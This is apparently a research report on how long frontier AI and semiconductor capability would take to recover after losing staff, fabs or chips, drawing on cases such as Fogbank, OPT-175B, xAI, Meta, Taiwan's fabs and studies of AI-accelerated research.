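The gap is wider for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 comparison in which the best open model at cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai (Zhipu), was six to seven months behind. The gap was about seven months in a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

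Most of the leading open models are Chinese, so the gap between China and the United States is similar. Kimi K2.6, released by the Chinese company Moonshot in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's scale. Two American models from November 2025, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, scored 149.7 and 153.5, so Kimi K2.6 was about five months behind. Chinese companies have stayed this close with far less computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax combined.

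Part of the explanation is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models. Distillation takes surprisingly little text: DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens (words and fragments of words) to pass much of R1's reasoning ability to smaller models. Ho calculates that MiniMax might have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude. He guesses that distillation can cut the computing a developer needs severalfold, but not tenfold.

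Distillation has other limits. DeepSeek distilled R1 into a model with 32 billion weights, which scored 73% on a mathematics contest where R1 scored 80%. A version with 1.5 billion weights scored only 29%. Distilled models may also do better on well-known tests than in general use. Training a model to reason well across many kinds of task still seems to require a lot of trial and error by the model itself, and the developer needs its own staff and equipment for that.

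Distillation makes the lags a poor measure of how fast a team could rebuild frontier AI by itself. A developer that can query the world's best model has a kind of help that Fujian Jinhua and the builders of China's lithography prototype never had. If every leading model went offline, a developer four months behind could need much longer than four months to reach the frontier on its own.

### When researchers change employers

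Anthropic's founders had already trained a frontier model when they left OpenAI around the end of 2020. Dario Amodei had been OpenAI's vice-president of research, and several of the others had worked on GPT-3. By December 2021 Anthropic had published work on a model with 52 billion weights, less than a third as many as GPT-3. It finished the first version of Claude in the summer of 2022, and in March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which was about as good as OpenAI's best model at the time.

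Three years is a long time for people who already knew how to do the work, but the company raised only $124 million in its first funding round and had to assemble staff, data and a supply of chips. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, less than two years after much of GPT-3's leadership left. The split left two companies able to train frontier models instead of one.

xAI got there faster with more money. Elon Musk announced the company in July 2023, with a founding team drawn from Google, DeepMind, OpenAI and elsewhere. It had a first chatbot by November, and built one of the world's largest AI data centres the following year. In July 2025 its Grok 4 scored 147.4 on Epoch AI's scale, level with OpenAI's o3 at 147.3. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 a month later. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that Grok 4 used more than seven times as much training computation as GPT-5. If that is even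 roughly right, xAI's computing power made up for a good deal of inexperience, much as Cottier's equation would suggest.

Meta had plenty of chips and thousands of AI staff, but its Llama 4 models disappointed in the spring of 2025. That summer it hired dozens of researchers from OpenAI, Google and other rivals, reportedly offering some of them more than $100 million, and put them in a new division under Alexandr Wang. In April 2026 the division released Muse Spark, which scored 155.1, compared with 155.3 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 two months earlier. Meta was close to the frontier again less than a year after the hiring began, though it had also spent heavily on chips, so the new researchers don't account for all of the recovery.

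The largest move nearly happened in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, which had offered them all jobs, and the board gave way within five days. Had the staff left, OpenAI would have kept its weights, code and records but lost nearly everyone who knew how to make the next model. No leading AI laboratory has yet lost nearly all its staff. Microsoft already had the chips and extensive rights to OpenAI's technology, and it would have gained the team intact. Judging by Anthropic and xAI, the team would probably have been training large models again within months.

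Thinking Machines Lab has lost co-founders more gradually. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, started it in early 2025 with several former colleagues. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reported in August 2026 that Lilian Weng had become the fourth co-founder to leave within a year. She was reportedly returning to OpenAI. The other three had already left when the company released Inkling, an open model with 975 billion weights, that July. Their departures evidently did not stop the company from training a large model, though they may have delayed the model or made it worse.

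Axios also reported that Google had recently lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic, and that several of Meta's expensive recruits had soon left. Such moves can interrupt projects and unsettle the people who stay, but the same small group of researchers keeps moving among companies that do similar work.

### Computing power or experience

Ho argues that computing power matters most in deciding which companies can compete at the frontier. He considers how a company with only a tenth of its rivals' computing power might make up the difference. It could invent better methods, but its rivals also have talented people and can run more experiments. It could copy its rivals' methods, but they can do the same. Distillation helps more than either, though probably not enough. He admits that the evidence is limited and that a breakthrough could change the picture.

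One of his observations also supports the case for experience. Zhipu and MiniMax use more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs, even though they can read the literature and study other companies' models. Presumably they are finding out for themselves what works on their own data and machines, as Meta had to do with OPT-175B. Developers therefore need some of their computing power to acquire judgement, and a team that had lost its experienced members would need more computing power for this.

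In 2026 Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, guessed that access to one leading company's private information would be about as useful to him as seeing all the semi-public information, including rumours, from 2.5 months in the future. The company staff he asked gave similar answers. He doubts that the companies have many important technical secrets, partly because open models are not far behind.

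This figure is low, but Shlegeris was asking what would help him make AI safer. He ranked algorithms and model designs as the least important insider knowledge for that purpose, but they would matter a great deal to a team trying to rebuild a frontier model. He also hears more from company researchers than most outsiders do. And an experienced team has more than information, since someone who had read every document at OpenAI would still have no experience of rescuing a failing training run.

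Lambert puts more weight on how a laboratory works. He thinks the teams that make the final decisions about a model have to stay small, share what they learn quickly, and let experimental results override senior managers' opinions. Many companies can hire good researchers who each do useful work and still fail to combine that work into a good model. He thought Google took a long time to get this right, and that Meta was still trying. Both had enormous computing resources, so their troubles are the best evidence that chips alone are not enough. Yet Lambert too calls computing power "the largest determining factor of success".

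Baviskar, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Elite Talent and Firm Productivity in the Age of AI*, describe frontier AI knowledge as highly tacit and fast-moving. They traced about 22,000 graduates and postdoctoral researchers trained by leading AI scientists, and found that American firms became 8% to 13% more productive after hiring them. The results are preliminary and mostly concern companies that use AI in other businesses. They suggest that skilled people bring valuable knowledge that their employers couldn't get simply by reading, but they don't show how many such people are needed to train a frontier model.

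The two positions conflict less than they seem to. A company apparently needs a minimum number of people who have trained large models before, and managers who let them work together properly. Among companies that have both, the one with the most computing power tends to do best. Anthropic, xAI and Thinking Machines each began with a founding group small enough to fit in one room, so the minimum is probably in the tens. If so, only a very thorough dispersal would leave the world without a group able to start again.

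This estimate relies on cases in which the field was active throughout. Meta's engineers used Nvidia's software and followed settings that other teams had published. The builders of RoseTTAFold had been working on the same problem for years. DeepSeek could hire from a large pool of people who were training models at the time, and Anthropic's founders had barely stopped training them. Many of the recent followers could also learn from the outputs of working models. None of these cases shows how well people would do after a long gap in the field, even if they had kept every file. Nobody has yet trained a frontier model with old records and hardly anyone left who had done the job before, as the workers who restarted Fogbank production had to do with that material.

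## AI systems as a store of the skill that made them

A team that started again from old records could use a surviving AI model to read the logbooks, write training code and suggest why a run is failing. The Fogbank workers had no comparable help, because existing warheads could not do any of the work of making new ones. The same is true of airliners, so the history of weapons and aircraft may make frontier AI look easier to lose than it is.

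The skills in a trained model are also hard to classify as either tacit or explicit knowledge. Post-training can give a model skills that nobody has described in words, yet they are stored in a file that anyone can copy. How much that file would help a team starting again depends on how much of the builders' own skill it also contains.

### What the models do inside the laboratories

The laboratories' own figures suggest that AI systems already do much of the work of building AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent guessed that they produced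 about four times as much with the newest model as they would have without AI.

In one incident, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the machines with very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found an obscure debugging option that caused the crashes, then confirmed a fix. It took about two hours to do what Anthropic estimates was two or three days' work. Meta's engineers spent much of their time on this sort of problem when they trained OPT-175B.

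Agents are models that carry out multi-step computer tasks by themselves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that agents in the company's research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a person worked. The company says it now has an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, and agents did very little high-level planning.

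By the autumn, the agents needed less help. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports OpenAI's later figures for tasks that agents completed without human intervention.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Researchers may also have got better at choosing what to delegate, so the models may not account for all of the improvement. In the same study, OpenAI asked 101 people what share of their team they would hypothetically trade for three months of access to frontier agents, and the median answer was 40%. This is the closest thing to a published exchange rate between people and models, but the respondents didn't have to make the trade and presumably didn't expect to be traded away themselves.

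The best outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, which evaluates AI systems, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models had improved at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and its guess that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can do little to test the estimate.

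All these figures measure how much AI helps people who already know the work. If AI doubled the pace of a fully staffed laboratory and half the staff then left, the pace could fall below its original level, because the people who left might be the ones whose decisions the agents had been carrying out.

Anthropic has tried to measure how well its models make that kind of decision. It found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed its models only the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the person had the better idea. It favored the best model's idea 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. At another 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. So a model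 can already give a useful second opinion to someone who has gone wrong, but a group that always followed its advice would do worse than good researchers at their best.

That may not last. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's staff sampled ideas from the work on GPT-6 Astra and credited them to people, but that the company's coding agent helped produce key insights for the pre-training of its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. At Anthropic, Claude led 26% of AI research and development work in August 2026, measured by how long the work would have taken people, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad request, under supervision. Some of the ratings behind the figure came from Claude.

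### Tests in which agents do the research

A group that inherited a laboratory's files would first have to get them working. CORE-Bench tests something close to this by giving an agent the code and data behind a published paper and asking it to reproduce the results. Agents succeeded on about 20% of the papers in 2024 and were close to the maximum score fifteen months later. Old code that no longer runs would once have taken new staff months to fix, but it is probably a minor obstacle now.

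Agents are also very good at improving something when someone else has defined success. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to get the same result in less time. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The speed-up depends on how slow the original code was, so this result doesn't mean that a frontier model could be trained 52 times faster.

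In a harder test, agents worked on an open question in AI safety, which is how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between their starting result and the best they could hope for. A group of Claude agents closed 97% of the gap in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing, and designed all the experiments themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

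*PostTrainBench* comes closest to testing whether agents could do a laboratory's job. Each agent gets a small model that has only been pre-trained, one Nvidia H100 chip and ten hours to do the post-training. According to *AutoTrainess* (2026), each run starts from one of four models and targets one of seven tests, in subjects such as mathematics, coding and health. The overall score gives more weight to the tests on which post-training by the models' developers gained least.

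An AI agent can beat a model's developer at post-training the model for a single test. *PostTrainBench* (2026) reports that an agent raised Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on calling software tools correctly, while Google's own post-trained version scored 67%. Google's team had thousands of hours of chip time, but it had to produce a model that was good at a wide range of tasks.

Results averaged over all seven tests are weaker. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) reports results for a method called Meta-Train, with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 as the agent. The agent raised the average score of one small model, Qwen3-4B, from 4.5 to 30.0, and that of another, SmolLM3-3B, from 4.6 to 23.0. The official versions score 44.8 and 46.6, so the agent achieved about 63% of the official improvement for Qwen3-4B and 44% for SmolLM3-3B. Its results were also inconsistent across models. On calling software tools,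 its version of Qwen3-4B scored 92% against the official version's 84%, but its version of SmolLM3-3B stayed at 6%, while the official version reached 67%.

Stronger agents would presumably do better. But these models have only three or four billion weights, so training them probably doesn't raise many of the problems that Meta's engineers had with OPT-175B. Nobody seems to have published a trial of whether people who have never trained a large model can do so with an AI's help.

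### Rebuilding a program from the finished product

In one field, AI has recovered lost knowledge from finished products alone. Hobbyists have long tried to rebuild the source code of old commercial video games, which the studios never released and have sometimes lost. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) describes how difficult this used to be, when a single game could take a team of volunteers years. In October 2026 their site, decomp.dev, announced that it was closing because AI had made the work so easy that it had broken the community around it. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* lists GoldenEye, Halo, Photoshop and bank mainframe software among the programs that people are now reverse-engineering with AI.

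Recovering a game's source code is difficult because the compiler, the program that turns human-readable source code into machine instructions, discards the comments, most of the names and much of the structure. To reconstruct the code, a hobbyist guesses at the source for one small piece, runs the guess through the same compiler, and compares the output with the original byte by byte. Any difference shows that the guess is wrong and roughly where. An agent can repeat this process thousands of times overnight.

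TechSpot attributes the AI's success to this answer key as much as to the AI itself. The agents didn't need the original programmers' judgement, because they could try something and see immediately whether it worked. The rebuilt code doesn't explain why the programmers chose one design over another, but it runs, which is enough for most users.

Quick checks can evidently substitute for a lot of tacit knowledge, so it matters how long checks take in the industries behind frontier AI. Engineers can test a piece of training software in minutes and a small model in hours. Testing a complete recipe for a frontier model takes months of chip time, and a full-length experiment in a fab also takes months, however much the company spends.

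### Help with work done by hand

Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a September 2026 survey of 637 scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years to later stages of research, such as physical experiments, and 41% reported a growing backlog of untested ideas. The survey recruited people through online panels and may have included too many keen users of AI.

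*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of AI help with physical work, which took place in a biology laboratory in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with hardly any laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Everyone had eight weeks, a well-equipped laboratory and no human teacher. Only four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) finished the main sequence of tasks.

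The groups differed a little more on the intermediate steps, where people with AI did better at 21 of the 22 that the researchers tracked. On the task where AI seemed to help most, 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, which fits Collins's view that some skills can be passed on only by showing them.

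The result was very different for tasks done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four tests where a comparison was possible. The contrast seems to show that models can supply explicit knowledge without improving hands-on knowledge.

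*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later study of the trial's records, draws on the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. It suggests that manual work was less of an obstacle in one task than the original analysis implied. The task began with a choice of materials and method, which needed no manual skill. Only 29 people in the AI group tried something that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. The original analysis had counted 56 people as having requested the right materials, which implied a success rate about half as high. But many of the 56 had asked for several materials and then used the wrong ones, often after bad advice.

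Those 29 may also have been the more careful people, so the manual part could be harder than it looks from the 41% figure. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes the 2025 models made. Some of what looked like a lack of manual skill was the result of wrong advice from the models, and their advice is improving quickly. The trial is also a severe test of whether AI could help restart a chip industry, because a government would use engineers from related fields, few of them complete beginners.

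Deciding what to do next in a laboratory is still difficult for models. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) took 20 real decisions from drug discovery and genomics, gave agents the records the scientists had at the time, and asked them for the next experiment. The two best agents met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on the laboratory's actual decisions. The agents usually understood the earlier experiments, and a one-sentence hint often showed that they had the knowledge they needed but had not recognized that it mattered. The sample is small, and the laboratory's choice was not always the only sensible one.

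### Chip design and fabs

Chip design is partly like software, because designers test a circuit in simulation long before anyone makes it. Google has used its AlphaChip program to arrange the circuit blocks on several generations of its AI chips. In 2025, its AlphaEvolve agent found a simpler version of an arithmetic circuit for one of those chips. In 2024, TSMC began using an Nvidia system for the heavy calculations needed to design lithography masks, and Nvidia said AI methods could roughly double the system's speed.

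In 2023 researchers at the toolmaker Lam Research reported what is still the most useful experiment on work inside the fab, a game in which engineers and computer algorithms had to find settings for a simulated etching machine at the lowest cost. The engineers did better in the early stages, when they had to find roughly the right region with almost no data, and the algorithms did better at the end, when the target was close and the tolerances were tight. The cheapest approach, in which an expert started and a computer finished, halved the cost. A fab that had lost its experts would have been left with the early stages, which the computers did badly. However, the experiment is rather old, and its algorithms had no training in physics or chemistry, whereas today's models have learned a great deal of both.

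Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Academia x Industry* that chipmaking is harder for AI to take over than programming. They are chip specialists at Meta, New York University and Stanford, and much of their argument concerns knowledge that engineers never write down. A designer remembers why the team allowed an exception to a timing rule, or how it worked around a power problem that affects only one manufacturing process. In the past, colleagues picked up fragments of this knowledge in reviews and debugging sessions, so a team lost only part of it when someone left. When agents do the work, they lack any knowledge that nobody recorded, and "no amount of model improvement can recover the lost expertise".

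Training data for chip design is scarce too. Models learned to program from billions of lines of public code and the accompanying bug reports and tests. Chip designs are covered by confidentiality agreements, come in proprietary formats, and often make sense only for one manufacturing process. Lee and colleagues warn that if a whole company disappeared, much of its unwritten knowledge would be permanently lost.

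Lost knowledge is not always lost permanently. Even a better model can't supply a fact it was never given, but a team can sometimes rediscover the fact by experiment, as the makers of Fogbank did with their impurity. The main harm is the delay while the experiments run. Suppose a fab needs eight full-length rounds of experiments to restore a process, each with three months of processing and a month of analysis and planning, for a total of 32 months. AI that did the analysis and planning instantly would save only eight months. AI that chose experiments so well that four rounds were enough would save 16, even if each round took as long as before. So in a fab, choosing experiments well saves more time than analysing and planning them faster, and the agents in LabBench were bad at choosing the next experiment.

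Agents may also be reducing the problem. OpenAI and Anthropic could both study how their researchers work because the agents leave a record of each session, including failed attempts. The OPT-175B logbook exists only because the engineers made the effort to write it. If a laboratory broke up today and someone preserved its agents' records, its successors could have a much longer log and use a model to search it.

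### Skills that people stop learning

As models improve, fewer people may learn to do the work without them. To test this, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin at Anthropic gave 52 mostly junior programmers tasks using an unfamiliar programming library, and gave a randomly chosen half an AI assistant. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (January 2026) reports that the programmers with AI scored 50% on a later quiz about the library, while the others scored 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill people most need to check an AI's work. The programmers with AI finished only slightly faster, and the difference in time could have been due to chance.

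Programmers who asked the AI to explain things learned far more than those who had it write the code. In an earlier trial, in 2023, Majeed Kazemitabaar and colleagues gave some of 69 young beginners an AI that wrote code, and found no harm when those beginners later had to work without it.

Experts can lose skill as well. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out possible growths during bowel examinations. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. This was not a randomised trial, and the workload or the patients may also have changed. If AI was the cause, a few months of using it in some examinations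 reduced the doctors' detection rate in the others by about a fifth.

Lee and colleagues see something similar in chip design, where students and engineers sometimes can't explain why an AI's solution works. They think this is more dangerous than it is in software, because nobody can patch a finished chip.

Another warning sign in the laboratories' own accounts is that staff now ask AI for help they used to get from colleagues. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours where researchers could bring their problems. Attendance has fallen as researchers ask agents instead, and one team has stopped holding them. An Anthropic employee said colleagues used to ask each other for small favours, and called each question that now goes to Claude "a lost bid for human collaboration". People learned a lot from these conversations that nobody wrote down, including who knew what. If Benjamin Sims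 was right that weapons laboratories depended on people knowing how to work with neighbouring specialists, AI laboratories may be losing that kind of knowledge even as their output rises.

Reliance on AI makes a dispersal less harmful if the models survive, but more harmful if they are lost. If a laboratory had lost its models in 2022, it would still have had staff who had built everything by hand. In a few years, staff might struggle to write a training program without AI help.

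### Weights and enough chips

All of this assumes that somebody still has the weights of a good model and the chips to run it. The strongest models are stored on a limited number of well-guarded machines, and their owners could lose them or have to delete them under a treaty. But the best open models would be nearly as useful to a team starting again, and far more people have copies of those.

Running the models takes relatively few chips. The Rundown AI reports that in October the median OpenAI researcher's use of agents would have cost $2,400 a day at list prices. At that rate, a hundred researchers working 250 days a year would use $60 million worth, less than a third of the estimated cost of GPT-4.5's pre-training. The experiments the agents propose need far more computing power than the agents themselves, and OpenAI expects computing power to limit research more as other obstacles shrink.

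Data centres already have enough chips for this, and could keep doing it for some years without new ones. But if the fabs had stopped, the stock would shrink as chips failed, and everyone who still wanted to use AI would be competing for the rest. So a model could help engineers rebuild a chip industry only while the existing chips still worked.

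## How long capability would take to return

Surviving AI models could help with a recovery, but how much would depend on how long the recovery takes and how long the chips last. The table lists the main cases described so far. Some were restarts, and in others a new team was trying to match an existing leader.

| Case | What stopped, and for how long | What survived | Time to recover or catch up | Main cause of delay |
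|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fogbank | Production, for about a decade | A pilot plant, few records, hardly any staff | 8 years, about 2 of them relearning | Construction, safety rules, funding |
| Plutonium pits | Production, for about 6 years | Los Alamos staff who still handled plutonium | About 11 years | Low urgency, certification without tests |
| Move to Stepnogorsk | Work at one Soviet weapons plant, for good | Other plants and their staff | A few years to most of a decade | An unfinished process, secrecy |
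| Lockheed TriStar | Output fell for several years but never stopped | Plant, drawings, suppliers | 17 months from zero to half its experience, in Benkard's equation | Layoffs and job changes |
| Fujian Jinhua | Foreign help and equipment, from 2018 | A plant and about 1,000 staff | Up to 6 years to small-scale output | Loss of process developers and suppliers |
| YMTC | Foreign help and new American tools, from 2022 | Its own engineers, a working process, spare parts | Just over 2 years | Replacing the tools |
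| TSMC in Arizona | Nothing, but the workforce was new | TSMC's fabs and experts in Taiwan | 3.5 years | Construction |
| Rapidus | Japanese work on new logic processes, for over a decade | Toolmakers, older engineers, IBM's help | Under 3 years to a prototype, 5 planned to volume production | Building the fab, with yield still unproven |
| China's EUV project | Nothing, since China never had the machine | ASML veterans, second-hand parts | 6 years to make light, 9 to 11 expected to make a chip | Optics |
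| OPT-175B | Nothing, since Meta was copying GPT-3 | Papers and free software | 78 days of work, 23 months to publication | Deciding to start |
| Meta after Llama 4 | Meta's place near the frontier, for about a year | Chips, code, most staff | Under a year | Hiring experienced researchers |

In most of the quick recoveries, people elsewhere were still doing the work. Arizona had TSMC's engineers, Rapidus had IBM's, and Meta could hire from its rivals. YMTC lost its outside help but kept a working process and the people who ran it. The teams that trained AI models could also test most of their ideas within hours or days.

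The slow recoveries usually required building a plant as well as training people. In Fogbank's case, relearning took only about a quarter of the recovery time, and the American government was in no hurry to make plutonium pits. By contrast, China's EUV project has had money and official backing throughout and still lacks the skill to make good enough mirrors. None of these cases involved a whole industry closing at once, so they are a poor guide to the worst losses.

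### How long the existing chips would last

Companies had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The H100 was the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Chips equivalent to between 12 and 16 million H100s were running. The total sold had tripled during 2025, so about 13 million were that year's sales. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continued through 2026, sales for the year would be equivalent to about 33 million H100s and the total would reach roughly 53 million. If installation took three months, about 40 million would be running at the end of the year.

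On these figures, nearly nine-tenths of this stock is less than two years old, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* can ignore retired chips without much error. About 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and 10% to China.

The common claim that AI chips last three years at most has a weak source. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* traces it to an anonymous investor's social media post quoting an anonymous Google employee. Better evidence comes from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019 on GPUs, the type of chip that does most AI work. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (2023) uses records of more than 30,000 of Titan's GPUs. Titan held fewer than 20,000 at a time, so its operators must have fitted over 10,000 replacements.

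Cooling made a large difference. *SSH-Net* (2026), a newer analysis of the same records, found that GPUs at the top of each cabinet survived less well than those at the bottom, where the cold air came in. Goedecke points out that over 95% of the GPUs in the bottom section lasted three years. After six years, between 60% and more than 90% were still working, depending on their position, which is a loss of about 2% to 8% a year.

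Training AI models may be harder on chips than Titan's scientific work was. David Bader, a professor of data science quoted in *How long can Big Tech's AI bet really last?* (2025), puts the failure rate at about 9% a year. The table applies that rate to 40 million H100-equivalents, and also shows a loss of 20% a year to allow for ageing and for failures of power supplies, cooling and network equipment.

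| Years without new chips | Left at 9% loss a year | Left at 20% loss a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 million (62%) | 13 million (33%) |
| 10 | 16 million (39%) | 4 million (11%) |
| 20 | 6 million (15%) | 0.5 million (1%) |

Nobody has run a large AI data centre for ten years, so the last two rows are guesses. But even half a million is more than the 386,000 that Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2024. Epoch AI also calculates that a million could handle dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at once. The existing chips could therefore be used to run models, and to train new ones, for at least ten years and probably twenty. The surviving chips would be spread over many sites, though, and a developer would have to gather them. Epoch AI estimates that the largest single data centre in 2026 has about 1.1 million.

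Accountants and investors give AI chips a shorter life than this because they estimate how long it will be until better chips replace them. Fortune (2026) describes a dispute between an investor who thinks the hardware may be worth little after three years and Amazon's Andy Jassy, who says five or six. Epoch AI found that chip designs since 2017 have been used for frontier training for a median of 3.9 years after release. According to Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), a working chip becomes uneconomical when its electricity and cooling cost more than its output earns. If nobody could make new chips, that output would sell for more, and owners would presumably keep old chips running until they broke.

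### Estimates for four kinds of loss

The ranges in the next table are rough estimates based on the cases above, not published forecasts. Each has perhaps a two-in-three chance of containing the true figure. Times for the company and Taiwan are counted from the loss, and times for the closures from the day people are allowed to start work again. The last column refers to advancing at about the old pace, since small improvements would come sooner.

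| Loss | Running existing models | Building an equally good model | Advancing the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company's training staff | No gap | 4 to 12 months | 1 to 3 years for the company, a few months at most for the world |
| All frontier training, for 10 years | No gap | 1 to 3 years | 2 to 5 years |
| Taiwan's leading fabs, but not their engineers | No gap | No gap | 3 to 6 years |
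| Taiwan's leading fabs and their engineers | No gap | No gap | 5 to 10 years |
| All fabs and toolmakers, for 10 years | No gap, on 10% to 40% of the chips | 1 to 4 years | 8 to 15 years |
| All fabs and toolmakers, for 20 years | Probably no gap, on 1% to 15% of the chips | 2 to 8 years | 12 to 25 years |

### One AI company loses its training staff

The company's customers would notice little at first, because its server engineers could keep the models running. Retraining the last model would take longer, but the new staff would have the code, the data and a record of what had worked. Alex Paino's guess that five to ten people could now retrain GPT-4 applies to people who already know OpenAI's systems. Newcomers would need a few months to learn them, and the training run would take months. Meta's engineers completed OPT-175B within about three months of getting their chips, so four months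 is a plausible minimum for retraining the last model.

The company would take one to three years to reach the lead again or come close to it. Meta reached that position in under a year, xAI in two years and Anthropic in just over three, though Meta had kept most of its own staff and Anthropic had little money at first. A company that could not hire anyone with experience might do worse than all three.

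The rest of the world would lose very little. The departing staff would probably keep training models elsewhere, as Anthropic's founders did. Even if they all retired, the world would still have the best open models, which were only about four months behind the best closed ones in May 2026.

### All frontier training stops for ten years

In this case, nobody trains anything near the frontier for ten years, but people keep running models and chipmakers keep replacing worn-out chips. A researcher who was 32 at the start would be 42 at the end. If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right that Soviet weapons scientists kept some of their skill for thirty years, most former AI researchers would still be useful after ten, though they would be out of practice and their teams would have broken up.

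The TriStar equation implies that hardly any of a factory's experience would remain after a ten-year stop, so it is safer to assume that these teams would start almost as beginners. But beginners in this field have learned fast. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in 2022, five years after researchers published the transformer, and the field invented most of its methods in that time. A team starting again would have the papers, the logbooks and an open model to help search them, so five years is a reasonable upper limit for returning to the old pace.

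Matching the best earlier model would take one to three years. The Fogbank workers relearned their process in about two years, and training teams see their results much sooner than chemical plant workers do. The new teams could also start from the best open model and perhaps improve it within months through more post-training. Larger training runs would bring back problems that don't appear in small models, like those OPT-175B had, and each serious attempt would take several months.

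More computing power would help too. Ben Cottier's calculation for GPT-3 suggests that a budget ten times larger can make up for a good deal of missing skill. If chips had improved for ten years in the meantime, ten times the computing power might not be expensive.

### The world loses Taiwan's fabs or engineers

Losing Taiwan would stop most of the growth in computing power, though people could still train and run models on chips they already had. Insurance Journal (2026) puts Taiwan's share of the most advanced logic chips at 62%, while the Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* says TSMC alone makes about 90% of leading-edge chips. The two sources presumably define "advanced" differently.

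The four largest designers of AI chips used only about 12% of the world's advanced logic output in 2025, though their share has probably grown since. If 10% to 38% of that output survived in Arizona, South Korea and elsewhere, governments could reserve much of it for AI. The designers would first have to adapt their chips to Samsung's or Intel's processes, which usually takes a year or more. They would also need new packaging plants to replace TSMC's. AI chip production might therefore partly recover in one to three years, well before anyone had replaced the lost fabs.

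The floods that hit Thailand's hard-drive industry in October 2011 suggest a rough minimum time for a full recovery, because the staff, the designs and most of the equipment makers survived. The flooded manufacturing centre was responsible for about a quarter of the world's production. *Slowing Moore's Law* reports that one plant restarted in December and that shipments recovered after about eleven months. Prices took two years to return to their pre-flood level, and the industry never made up the lost progress.

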